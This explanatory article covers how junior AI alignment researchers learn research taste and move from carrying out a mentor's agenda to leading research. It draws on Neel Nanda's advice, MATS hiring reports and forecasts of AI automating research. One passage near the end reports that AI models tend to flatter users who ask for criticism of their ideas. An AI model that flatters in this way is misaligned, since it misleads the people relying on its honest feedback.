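# How junior AI alignment researchers learn to lead research rather than carry out assigned tasks

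## What a research lead decides and an executor does not

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Much of it is experimental work, which involves writing code, running models and reading the results. Somebody also has to decide which experiments are worth the time, what a strange result means and when to give up on an idea. Newcomers normally begin by running experiments on a problem that a more senior person has picked, and some later pick the problems themselves. The researcher Neel Nanda gives one of the most detailed accounts of this change in a 2025 series of posts. He argues that people can learn the judgment these decisions require, and that they should rely on a mentor's judgment at first and gradually replace it with their own.

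Nanda runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models. He is a former pure mathematician without a PhD. He joined the company as an individual researcher and ended up in charge of the team, and he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had not known whether he would be good at running it. By April 2025 he had supervised more than 20 papers, and MATS, a research fellowship, says about 60 of its junior researchers have worked with him. His advice comes from that experience, in a field where an experiment often takes minutes or hours. He hopes it also applies to other empirical sciences where researchers quickly find out whether a decision was good, but he is less sure about other fields.

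MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is "an independent research and educational seminar program", according to DMANET's mailing-list notice *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025). It pairs junior researchers, called scholars or more recently fellows, with experienced mentors in AI alignment, security and governance. The scholars under one mentor or team of mentors form a stream. MATS's *Summer 2026* says each stream shares a research agenda, a connected set of problems that will last a year or more. MATS provides funding, housing, offices and research management, partly to make mentoring easier for busy people. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, puts the summer 2026 cohort at 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the largest so far. Scholars join someone else's agenda, and MATS hopes they will later join safety organisations, found new ones or work independently.

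### Three degrees of responsibility

An executor carries out experiments or other tasks that someone else has chosen. A project owner makes the decisions within one project but does not set the wider agenda. A research lead chooses the research direction, sets its priorities and is responsible for the result, often while supervising others.

Nanda's own work has examples of the upper two. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), he explained why his team was giving up its ambition to reverse-engineer models completely in favour of work that it could validate on today's models. That was a lead's decision because it changed which projects the team would consider. The scholars in his stream work in pairs on a paper for twelve weeks, and each pair sees him for an hour and a half a week, according to his call for applications, *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*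 (2025). With so little contact, each pair must make most of the daily choices itself, so the scholars are project owners inside an agenda that Nanda has largely set.

The label "research lead" predates these posts and comes from career advice. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team, wrote a guide for aspiring alignment researchers, *FAQ* (2021), which seems to have divided the field's jobs into research leads and "research helpers". Charlie Rogers-Smith copied Shah's list of roles almost whole into *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), a guide that Nanda helped him start, which calls the helpers "research contributors". According to the list, leads add value mainly by choosing and leading good projects, and contributors mainly by executing projects quickly. For experimental work, leads need strong research taste and moderate programming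 skills, while contributors need the reverse.

According to the list, nobody can fully separate deciding from executing, since leads still have to execute and contributors still have to choose how to move a project forward. At the time, DeepMind gave the two roles different titles, Research Scientist and Research Engineer. Either could lead a project if they convinced a manager and collaborators that it was worth doing, but the company explicitly expected this only of scientists. An engineer who convinced them became a project owner, a position that has no name in the two-role scheme.

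Later writers emphasise different parts of the role. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, credit Shah for the term and define a research lead as someone who "generates (and filters) research ideas and determines how to respond to results". They think leads stand out for their skill at developing whole agendas. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, which draws on Rogers-Smith, adds managing a team, though an independent researcher may have an agenda and nobody to manage. Nanda writes about taste, prioritisation and independent work. In his guide for beginners, *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), he calls setting one's own agenda "a crucial and difficult skill", which is close to what Gleave means by leading.

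### The decisions inside a project

Job titles don't specify what a research lead decides. *How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025) divides research into four stages: ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation. Each stage has its own aim and requires choices that no protocol settles. A lead and an executor might take up one of Nanda's sample questions: what changes in a language model during chat fine-tuning, the additional training that turns a text predictor into an assistant?

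**Ideation** is the choice of a problem. The lead judges whether earlier work has already answered the question, whether a few months of work could plausibly answer it, and whether the answer would matter to anyone. The lead also picks models that are small enough for quick experiments and realistic enough to make the findings interesting. The executor is told only the resulting task, such as comparing a particular base model with its chat version. Nanda counts generating good ideas among the slowest research skills to learn, and he advises beginners to start without it by taking a problem from a mentor or extending an existing paper for their first project or two.

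**Exploration** starts when the team has a topic but does not yet know the right questions. Its aim is to gain information, or what Nanda calls "surface area" on the problem. He reports that people often spend more than half of a project in this stage, and that junior researchers get stuck because they believe they should already have a hypothesis and a plan. In the example, the executor gets an instruction such as "run these prompts through both models and plot where their internal activity differs". The lead picks the prompts, looks at the plots and decides what to investigate further. Suppose the difference is largest at the special token that marks the end of the user's turn. This could be a real clue, or it could be an accident of formatting, since that token may almost never have appeared in the base model's training data. The lead has to decide whether to spend the next three days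 on it.

**Understanding** begins once the researcher has a hypothesis definite enough to write down and some idea of what evidence would count for or against it. The aim is to convince oneself that the hypothesis is true or false. Nanda's sample hypothesis is that chat models store a summary of the user's prompt in that end-of-turn token. An executor might be asked to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off the model's internal activity, to recover the prompt's topic from the token. Suppose the probe identifies the topic correctly nine times out of ten.

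The lead has to judge how much this result shows, which may be little. In these models each position can draw on all the text before it, so information about the topic may be present almost anywhere after the prompt. A careful lead would therefore ask for the same probe on neighbouring tokens and on the base model. A further test, activation patching, copies the internal activity at the token from one run of the model into another run with a different prompt. If the answer shifts towards the first prompt's topic, the model is using the information at that token, but if nothing changes, the information may be present and unused. Nanda's ideal experiment separates several plausible hypotheses in this way and is practical to run. To find one, he tries to imagine that a hypothesis is true and asks what else would have to be true.

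**Distillation** turns the findings into a few claims that a sceptical outsider can check. The evidence must be stronger than in the previous stage, because the outsider has not watched it come in. The lead decides what the paper will claim, while the executor may get a list of figures to produce and experiments to repeat on randomly chosen prompts. If the probe succeeded but the patching did nothing, the lead can no longer claim that "the model stores a summary there and uses it". The lead can publish the smaller finding, go back to exploration, or pivot to a more promising direction. Nanda typically tells his scholars to start this stage a month before a conference deadline, since people often discover that an experiment is missing only when they try to write the argument down.

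### Research taste

Nanda uses the term "research taste" for what guides these choices. He defines it broadly, as the intuitions and judgment a researcher relies on whenever a decision is open-ended and there is no obvious way to find the right answer. Others use the term more narrowly. In a footnote to the document version of *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, Rogers-Smith describes it as the ability to judge whether a research question is worth pursuing, which covers little beyond ideation. Nanda prefers the wider definition because judgment seems to him a fairly general skill, so getting better at one part of it often helps with the others. This is a belief from experience, and he offers no test of it. If he is right, a junior researcher who decides which odd plot to investigate is already training some of the judgment needed to choose a problem later.

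Nanda divides taste into four parts. Intuition is the fast reaction of excitement, boredom or suspicion, which in the example makes someone stop at the end-of-turn token. A conceptual framework is explicit knowledge of how models work and what each technique can show. Without it, a researcher would take the probe's success as proof. The strategic picture covers which problems matter, what people have already tried and what would count as new. Nanda is motivated partly by the safety of very capable future AI, so for him it also includes whether a result would help with that. Conviction is the belief in a direction that keeps a researcher working on it through a bad fortnight.

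Intuition, a research framework, a strategic picture and conviction develop at different speeds. Gleave and colleagues, who on the whole recommend doctoral study, think a PhD trains people very well to predict whether a project will work but teaches them very little about whether its result matters for safety. That would leave a new graduate with good intuition and a sound framework but a thin strategic picture. Nanda observes that people generally develop conviction well before their ideas are any good, and he often mentors researchers who arrive too attached to a flawed idea. Seeing a few of their favourite ideas fail tends to help them.

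He thinks talent plays a part, but that taste is mostly learned. He compares the process to training a neural network on very little data. An experiment can show within a day whether its design was sound, but finding out whether a problem was a good choice may take months. He therefore puts the skills with faster feedback first. A mentor has already learned from choosing problems, so a beginner who relies on the mentor's choices can spend the early months on those skills.

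### Three mindsets

Taste is about which option to choose. Nanda also describes truth-seeking, prioritisation and moving fast as habits of mind that he wants at every stage, whoever is choosing.

Truth-seeking means actively looking for ways one's own results could be wrong. Nanda guesses that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors were not sceptical enough, so he wants researchers to put a lot of effort into looking for dull explanations. He recommends a loosely Bayesian test, in which the researcher asks whether an observation was more likely under one hypothesis than under its rival, and not just whether the favoured hypothesis predicted it. In the chat-model example, the researcher would compare how likely the probe is to succeed if the token holds a special summary with how likely it is to succeed if the token does not. If the probe would do about as well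 on any later token, the two likelihoods are nearly equal, and nine correct answers out of ten should hardly change anyone's confidence that the token is special. Nanda adds that during exploration, researchers should assign most of the probability to an explanation that nobody has thought of yet.

Prioritisation is choosing what to spend limited research time on. Nanda writes down his goals in three tiers: an overall goal that takes months, a sub-goal that takes weeks and an objective for the next few days. The tiers match the degrees of responsibility fairly well. An executor is given the objective, a project owner sets objectives and sub-goals, and a lead also chooses the overall goal. Nanda advises deciding and executing at separate times, checking at least once a day whether the current task is still the best one and otherwise following the plan without worrying about it. A lead who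 also runs experiments has to switch between deciding and executing.

Moving fast depends more on how soon a researcher finds out that an idea is wrong than on long hours. Nanda advises asking how one could discover as quickly as possible that a direction is doomed, and running a quick, rough experiment before a slow, conclusive one. Moving fast also means acting on a best guess, since a researcher can never know the correct next step in advance. In the later guide, he renamed this mindset productivity because he thought the old name might have confused people, and he widened it to include asking for help, managing tasks and protecting time for concentration. He writes there that the best researchers he has worked with get more than twice as much done as the merely good ones.

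Nanda's advice to borrow a mentor's priorities has a limit, even for beginners. A mentor usually has a better general sense of what tends to work, but the junior researcher has spent all week with the data, and Nanda thinks this can let them make a better decision than a very senior researcher would.

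## Whether the field is short of research leads

AI safety organisations have few openings for people who want to set a new agenda and many for people who can run experiments with good judgment. They are also short of experienced researchers to supervise juniors. Most of the published evidence comes from MATS, which interviewed people across the field in early 2024 and again in late 2025.

### What employers wanted in 2024

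MATS began the first round of interviews to check the common claim that AI safety was held back mainly by a lack of research leadership. Its staff interviewed 31 people anonymously, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders, and concluded that the claim was partly right. It applied mostly to mid-sized organisations that needed more people to run things, and even there soft skills often mattered more than original insight. Smaller organisations had usually formed around a founder's vision and already had plenty of ideas to work on.

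In a 2024 report, MATS sorted people into three archetypes. A Connector links theory to experiment and creates new agendas. An Iterator is a strong experimenter who gets results quickly, usually on an existing agenda, and uses each result to choose what to try next. An Amplifier knows enough to do research but contributes most by managing people and projects or by communicating. MATS added that few people fit only one archetype.

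Safety teams at the large AI companies mostly wanted experienced Iterators, because they had a backlog of experiments to run and questions to turn into experiments. Technical organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted Iterators. They rarely wanted another Connector, since most of them existed to pursue one Connector's ideas. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted Amplifiers. Funders of independent researchers preferred proposals on a few established directions to speculative new agendas. Academics also wanted Iterators most, though they valued Connectors more than the companies and small organisations did.

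One of the report's authors later said that many interviewees had wanted roughly 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. If taken literally, that is two or three Connectors in every hundred hires. So many aspiring Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programmes that MATS staff thought the field might be attracting too many inexperienced ones. One interviewee, asked whether their organisation could use another "big ideas" person, said the ideas would have to be really good, because plenty of such people had poor ones.

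An Iterator can be an executor, a project owner or a research lead, depending on experience, so these proportions don't mean that employers wanted 50 executors for every lead. A beginner may work on a problem simply because someone said it was useful. An experienced Iterator predicts how experiments will turn out, chooses the follow-ups and is pickier about problems. MATS gave Nanda as an example of an Iterator, and he sets the agenda for a whole team. The author who gave the proportions thought each agenda could probably absorb more than a hundred Iterators if there were enough managers and money, especially if the Iterators had enough research taste to design their own follow-up experiments.

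MATS decided to admit mostly Iterators, partly because it expected that with enough experience they would often do well in roles suited to Connectors. Developing a Connector directly looked much harder because it takes long study and regular debate with busy experts, and produces few results along the way. Nanda's advice to borrow a mentor's agenda first fits this approach well.

A reader of the 2024 report objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The objection is a good one, because organisations seldom hire someone to start a competing agenda, so interviews with employers probably understate how much a good new agenda would be worth to the field. The objection is less help to a junior researcher who needs a job, because a Connector whom nobody will hire has to persuade a funder instead, and the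 funders were sceptical too.

### Too few people to supervise

By the end of 2025, the main complaint was about supervision. John Teichman's report for MATS Research, based on interviews he conducted with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of that year, describes a bottleneck that money alone does not remove. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops. An organisation with no spare mentoring capacity can't train anyone, so it hires only people who need very little supervision, mostly experienced researchers who can set an agenda and work alone. Juniors then struggle to get the jobs in which they would gain that experience, which presumably keeps future supervisors scarce as well. A few larger organisations had room for more people but couldn't hire them because of internal limits on headcount.

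Employers in this position fear hiring the wrong person. They rely most on having worked with a candidate or on a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague, and they learn much less from credentials, interviews or even publications. Fellowships matter partly because they give a mentor months to watch someone work, but interviewees said three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. A good paper may not show the difference, because the mentor may have chosen the problem and steered the fellow away from dead ends.

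Some interviewees wanted mentors to write a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Others suggested four-week work trials, which would screen four or five times as many candidates but produce less research. A trial that short might show whether someone fits into a team, but it would show little about whether they choose good problems. A fellow who hopes to lead benefits from a mentor who can say which decisions the fellow made and how they turned out.

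Technical organisations still preferred Iterators when Teichman spoke to them, but most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the everyday experimental work. Interviewees' predictions in 2024 had shown no consistent pattern. MATS later told a reader that AI companies were starting to look for a mixture of Connector and Iterator, or at least Iterators with exceptional taste.

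Organisations prefer Iterators but also insist on people who can work without supervision, probably because they want project owners. There are many more jobs for project owners than for people who set the research agenda, and owning a project is a natural way to learn to set an agenda.

Teichman calls the report a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS picked the organisations from its own view of the field, and because it raises money to train researchers, it has an interest in how people see the shortage. It has not formally checked how well the 2024 findings held up. The scarcity of supervisors is a more reliable finding than the shift towards Connectors, because interviewees were describing a problem they already had, while the shift was only their forecast.

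### Other shortages

Other people in the field think managers, founders or generalists are harder to find than researchers. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* reports the views of Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS. It calls research management a substantial bottleneck, because people who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves. A research manager helps researchers plan, get past obstacles and keep to their commitments, without directing the science. Former project managers and executive coaches can do this well. 80,000 Hours also lists founders, communicators, mid-career professionals and executives who have run teams of 30 or more.

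There are far more training places for research than for other kinds of work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) reports that 2,000 to 2,500 people are expected to finish technical research fellowships in 2026, although many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run training programmes, count about 20 research fellowships and roughly seven for other kinds of work, which together take around 300 fellows a year. They add that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research vacancy may attract hundreds of applicants but no more than five who meet the core requirements.

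Kairos and Constellation published these figures to announce a residency for generalists, so they too have something to promote. They say generalists are harder to find than researchers, but are careful not to claim that generalists do more good. They also think the field now gains less from each additional researcher, especially from those outside the top tenth. The fellowship figures fit Teichman's account, because each new group of fellows needs supervision at once but can't supervise others until years later.

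Zurek, who had been in the field for four months, reviewed about three years of posts and documents on hiring. He found fairly good evidence of a shortage of senior researchers, but only anecdotes and guesswork behind the supposed shortages of leaders and founders. Zurek also warns that much of the writing about these shortages comes from a few sources, chiefly Kidd and MATS. The two MATS reports and the 80,000 Hours article are therefore closer to one well-informed source than to three independent ones.

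The shortage of supervisors covers two different jobs, research manager and research lead. A manager with no gift for research can still help a junior researcher who has fallen behind because experiments keep failing and a collaborator has stopped replying. But a junior researcher who has a striking result and doesn't know whether it means anything needs someone with research taste to look at it. Hiring more managers would give leads more time for such questions, but it would not produce more leads.

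Some jobs require both technical knowledge and management skills. One person with long experience of hiring in the field, replying to an essay about the neglect of non-research careers, said they would choose a researcher who had moved into management over a technology manager with a business degree for a senior management post. They argued that the researcher could learn to manage people adequately, but the manager could not learn enough of the technical side to prioritise well. A few years of technical work may therefore be a good start towards management for people who prefer helping others do research to choosing the research themselves.

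### What gets a researcher hired

Nanda writes in a guide for beginners that hiring managers take a risk on little information, and that every applicant is trying to look like the perfect fit, so managers look for evidence that is hard to fake. The best evidence, in Nanda's view, is a public record of projects that the applicant carried out from beginning to end. If the record is strong enough, interviews may only check for warning signs and confirm that the applicant can write code and run experiments.

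Nanda writes that managers look for research taste, and that the ability to find great ideas and carry them out is rare and very valuable. He also lists experiment design, knowledge of the field, productivity and scepticism about one's own results. He says productivity is very hard to judge in an interview, which makes a track record and trusted references more important.

He gives engineering more weight than an aspiring lead might expect. One of the most common reasons his team turns down seemingly promising researchers is that their engineering isn't strong enough. Researchers need to be able to write a quick experiment in a notebook, but at a large company they also have to find their way around a huge codebase, design complicated software and write code that others can maintain. These additional skills matter less to academics and independent researchers. When he wrote this in 2025,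 he thought AI was already changing engineering a great deal, but he expected the deeper skills to be much harder to automate than the shallow ones.

A junior researcher who skips the technical work to focus on big questions therefore takes a risk. Good taste is rare, but an employer may never see it in someone who can't work with the team's code. Such a researcher also runs fewer experiments and gets fewer chances to learn whether a decision was right.

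### How automation changes the value of judgment

Employers expect Connectors to become more valuable because AI is making experiments easier to run. A team that can run ten times as many experiments has more options to choose from and more results to evaluate. Teichman's interviewees had seen something similar in software. Senior engineers got more out of AI coding tools because they noticed when the generated code was badly designed, while junior engineers often accepted bad code that someone then had to rewrite. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. This is a good reason to develop judgment, provided that AI remains much better at execution than at judgment.

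Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the field is still short of research leads. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.

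The speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers, according to a summary of the assessment by Globaia. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw "signs of life".

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also estimates how much of its research and development AI carries out. Its model Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI leads a task if it can do most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy. The percentages are rough because Anthropic drew up the list of tasks from about 15,000 examples in its internal records,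 and Claude itself investigated and rated them.

"Leading" here means turning a high-level instruction into finished work. An AI that does this is a very capable executor, or perhaps a project owner, but it isn't leading research, because someone else has still decided that the work is worth doing. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months does show how quickly AI is taking over the decisions inside a task. A junior researcher who can only judge how to carry out an instruction is therefore in a weaker position than one who can also judge whether the instruction was sensible.

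The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that the remaining gap will protect human researchers for long. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" in mathematics, even though it has become good at proofs. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, without that ability. He thinks AI research depends on it even less, because companies want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, and an AI can test huge numbers of them without a new theory.

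Patel's argument is strongest where a metric shows whether an idea worked, and much alignment research has no such metric. An AI agent could quickly run every test on the end-of-turn token in Nanda's chat-model example, but it would have no benchmark for judging whether the answer matters for safety. Human judgment may therefore stay useful for longer in alignment than in work on making models more capable. This is far from certain, though, and Kairos and Constellation think it plausible that AI will automate safety research sooner than most other kinds of work.

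Forecasts of when AI will also take over judgment differ widely. In November 2026, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Two weeks later he hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil gave about a 20% chance that a runaway acceleration would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

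Suppose a junior researcher starting now needs three years to become a research lead. If Patel is right, AI may match the best human researchers before that training is over. On Erdil's median forecast, the researcher would have about ten years in the role. Nobody can tell a beginner which forecast to plan for, but some ways of preparing waste less time if the earlier date is right. Three years spent on a private agenda that nobody will fund could produce very little. Someone who spends those years on a mentor's agenda, gradually taking over more of the decisions, can produce useful work from early on. They would also learn to tell a sound experiment from a misleading one, a skill they will need for as long as people have to check AI's research.

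## How a junior researcher practises making the decisions

Nanda's September 2025 guide for beginners divides the training into three stages. The first takes at most a month, or about 200 working hours. In it, the beginner codes a small language model from scratch, learns the main interpretability techniques well enough to program them, and skims the literature. Nanda wants people to move on after a month even if they don't feel ready, because academically inclined newcomers often read papers for months before they run any experiments.

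The beginner spends the next two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, without trying to find an important problem. They might reproduce the main result of a published paper and then extend it, for example by checking whether a method for switching off a model's refusals also works on a newer model. Writing up the result is optional. The projects then gradually grow into research sprints of one or two weeks, each ending in a decision to continue or pivot. Nanda asks people to start practising generating ideas and writing for the public only at this stage. A sprint that keeps going well becomes a full project.

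### Fast feedback first

The stages follow Nanda's rule of practising the skills with the fastest feedback first. Crashes in code show up within minutes, and a researcher who misreads a plot can often discover the mistake the same afternoon. Each attempt at exploring without getting stuck takes days. It takes weeks to find out whether an experiment deserved priority or whether a pivot was wise. If an experiment takes a day and a project takes three months, a researcher gets a couple of hundred lessons a year in running experiments and four in choosing problems.

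Junior researchers who borrow a problem from a mentor or a paper can put off learning to choose problems, which is the slowest skill to develop. Borrowing also makes early failures easier to interpret. If an experienced researcher thought the problem was sound, a beginner whose project fails can start by looking for faults in the experiments rather than wondering whether the question was hopeless.

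### Exercises for borrowing a mentor's judgment

Nanda compares a mentor's feedback to supervised data and a researcher's own projects to slow reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, a model trains on examples with correct answers, while in reinforcement learning it trains on rewards that may come long after the actions that earned them, which makes it hard to tell which actions those were. A project that fails after three months gives the researcher one signal about perhaps a hundred decisions, whereas a mentor can discuss ten of those decisions in half an hour. The comparison is a little generous to mentors, because their answers are opinions and may be wrong.

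Nanda credits the interpretability researcher Chris Olah with inspiring his exercises. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Olah observes that researchers get only a few real tests of their ideas each year and suggests ways to get much more feedback, though of lower quality. One is to ask a respected mentor to rate a list of ideas from 1 to 10, reflect on the ratings, and then discuss the disagreements.

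In Nanda's version, the junior researcher sets aside at least an hour and writes down 20 or more ideas, drawing on a running list of things that puzzled them in earlier projects. They privately score each idea out of ten before looking at the mentor's scores, then ask why any scores differ a lot. For the few most promising ideas, they write down what success would look like, what skills and computing power the work needs, and how surprised they would be if a month's work turned up nothing interesting.

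The same method works for everyday decisions. Before a meeting, the junior researcher lists their questions and predicts the mentor's answer to each, with reasons. If they predict that the mentor will choose experiment B and the mentor chooses A, they learn both what to do next and that their reasoning has a gap, and they can ask what they overlooked. They then repeat the mentor's argument in their own words and ask for corrections. Nanda calls this paraphrasing one of his most effective tactics for learning from people.

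Papers can partly replace a mentor. The junior reads the introduction, predicts the methods and main results, and then reads the rest to compare. Failures are seldom published, so papers are a biased sample. Olah adds another source of feedback. When another group publishes an idea the junior once had, the junior can check whether it turned out as expected without doing the project, though being beaten to it can be unpleasant.

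Each short project ends with a post-mortem of at least an hour, in which the researcher reviews what they tried, what worked, which mistakes they made and what they would change. Nanda also recommends writing down why an experiment seemed worth running and checking later whether the reason was good, because it is otherwise hard to tell a sound decision from a lucky one. In the sprint stage, the post-mortem comes before the decision to continue or pivot, so its lessons can affect the choice.

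### An invented example

Suppose a junior researcher and a mentor separately score five ideas about chat models. The people, ideas and scores are all made up.

| Idea | Junior | Mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat an earlier probing experiment on five more models | 5 | 4 |
| Design a new tool for splitting a model's internal activity into meaningful parts | 9 | 3 |
| Find out why a model abandons a correct answer when the user doubts it | 6 | 8 |
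| Test a published method for switching off refusals on a newer model | 4 | 6 |
| Compare how a model represents polite and rude prompts | 7 | 5 |

They start with the new tool, where they differ by six points. The junior likes it because the mathematics is elegant and nobody has published it. The mentor replies that several groups have spent a year on similar tools with few results, and that this one would take a month of work to produce any result. The junior paraphrases this as "new tools are a waste of time". The mentor corrects them, explaining that a new tool is worth building when someone can name a task that the existing ones fail at, and that there is no such task in the proposal.

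The junior now asks of every idea on the list what it would let them do that they can't do now. They lower their scores for the tool to 4 and for the comparison of polite and rude prompts to 5, because they have no good answer for either. They choose the project on abandoned answers for a one-week sprint and write down a prediction, with 70% confidence, that the correct answer will still be detectable inside the model after the model abandons it. They also set aside two days to look for a task on which the existing tools fail. If they find one, the mentor's score of 3 was probably too low.

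### When to stop

Nanda suggests when to give up on an approach or a problem. In the short projects, two hours without learning anything is a reason to try another approach, and two or three dead ends are a good enough reason to choose another problem. In the sprints, he says the researcher should probably change approach after five hours without learning anything and seriously consider a pivot after two days. An experiment that rules out an explanation counts as learning, so a run of negative results is not necessarily a reason to change course.

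At the end of a sprint, the default is to pivot unless the project looks truly promising. Researchers who have just spent two weeks on an idea will usually find a reason to spend a third, and the default means they need a good one. This rule will end some projects that only needed more time, but a beginner loses fairly little when that happens, since most of the value of early projects is in what they teach.

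Nanda's team, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives experienced researchers similar advice. In the post announcing its change of direction, the team recommends a time limit on curiosity-driven exploration, followed by a "proxy task", a concrete test of whether the new understanding is useful. Olah suggests that every year or two, researchers take a week or two to list the most promising directions and ask which they would choose if they were starting from scratch.

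### How the practice goes wrong

The early conviction that Nanda sees in beginners can feel like good judgment to the person who has it. He suggests that they write down what they expect, pursue the idea and see how it fails, rather than suppress the conviction. If the project lasts only a few days, they learn from the failure without losing much time. He also treats an exciting result as more likely than usual to be false, since most true results are dull and many false ones are exciting.

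Some junior researchers get absorbed in a single anomaly and spend a week on it. Nanda tries to prevent this by having them stop every hour or two to ask whether they are still learning. Others change projects whenever they get stuck, so they never learn how to get unstuck. They need to try a few things before giving up, such as reading the model's outputs, changing the prompt or spending five minutes listing possible explanations. Advice that helps one group harms the other, and Nanda thinks most people know which habit they have and should ignore advice meant for the opposite one.

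Waiting to be told what to do is harder to notice, because it can look like diligence. A junior who brings an open question to every meeting may get excellent answers and finish a good paper without making a decision. Predicting the answer beforehand at least makes them form a view. Reading can also be a way of waiting. When a new graduate asked how long to spend choosing a research area before learning the basics, Nanda answered that trying some of the basics was one of the best ways to choose, for example through a weekend project. Olah likewise warns against searching for the perfect problem before doing any research, and suggests helping with someone else's project first.

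### How far to trust the scores

Neither Nanda nor Olah reports a trial of these exercises. Olah thinks exercises like these helped improve his own taste, and he believes they have helped the occasional person he mentored, but he calls himself "hardly an expert" and the piece a rough note. Nanda's evidence is his experience as a supervisor. Research on how well experts judge ideas gives some indication of how much a junior researcher can learn from a mentor's scores.

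In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea, taking about 100 hours on average. Experts had scored the ideas beforehand, and other experts reviewed the finished projects. For the 19 ideas written by people, the correlation between overall scores before and after execution was only 0.16. With so few ideas, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about -0.3 to 0.6. The first reviewers often assumed that the experiments would work. Some had also been impressed by plans that proved impractical, such as a study with native speakers of many languages, which the researcher replaced with automatic scoring.

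Experts did no better when they had to predict a measurable result. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 specialists which of two competing methods had scored higher on a set of benchmarks. Five specialists judged each of the 45 pairs, and their majority was right 48.9% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. Individuals agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, not much more than the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random. A mentor who knows the junior's project may well do better than specialists who spent nine minutes on each pair of summaries. Even so, a junior should treat the mentor's score as one noisy opinion and pay more attention to the reasons behind it.

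The same study gives some support to practising on known outcomes. Wen and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 earlier pairs of methods, labelled with the winner, and its accuracy on new pairs rose from 52% to 77%. Past results therefore contain patterns that help predict later ones. A person won't work through that many pairs, and may not learn from them as a model does, but a junior researcher could still cover a paper's results and guess which method won, as long as they can't tell which one the paper introduced. This would train only part of research taste. The study left out papers aimed mainly at understanding, which include most interpretability work, and a benchmark can't show whether a question was worth asking.

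Juniors without a mentor can ask an AI model for criticism. Nanda recommends telling it that the idea is somebody else's, because models tend to flatter the user. There is less reason to imitate a model's research taste. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from AI agents with what human researchers in the same areas went on to do, and found that the agents' taste fell well short of the human communities'. The proposals matched human papers much more often on the problem and the motivation than on the concrete approach. The comparison scored proposals by their resemblance to human choices, so a good idea that nobody had pursued would score badly. The results still suggest that a junior should be most careful with an AI's advice on how to turn a topic into a research plan.

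### Copying a mentor's mistakes

The exercises teach a junior to predict a particular mentor's judgments, and the mentor may be wrong. Nanda warns that many mentors are not great researchers, and that some have poor taste or taste that doesn't suit interpretability. On Olah's page, other researchers object more strongly. Christian Szegedy said that most of his research errors came from listening to respected mentors' criticisms, while most of his best work was on ideas that everybody had initially dismissed. Sergey Gorbunov advised graduate students not to listen to their advisers at all. Olah saw a lot of truth in Szegedy's remark but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed are rarely asked for advice. He suspected that many PhD students would find it very hard to set their own agenda from the start, though others would thrive.

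Even a good mentor's preferences go out of date, as some of Nanda's have. His guide lists several past fads in interpretability, including his own work on toy models and a type of paper he had recently co-authored. His team has since given up on complete reverse engineering, partly because progress was disappointing. A scholar who had copied his favourite topics a few years earlier would have had to drop some of them. Research habits seem to last longer. Google DeepMind's team reports that interpretability researchers' skills, tools and tastes transfer well to problems outside the traditional field. A junior researcher therefore has more to gain from learning why a mentor distrusts a result than from learning which topics the mentor likes.

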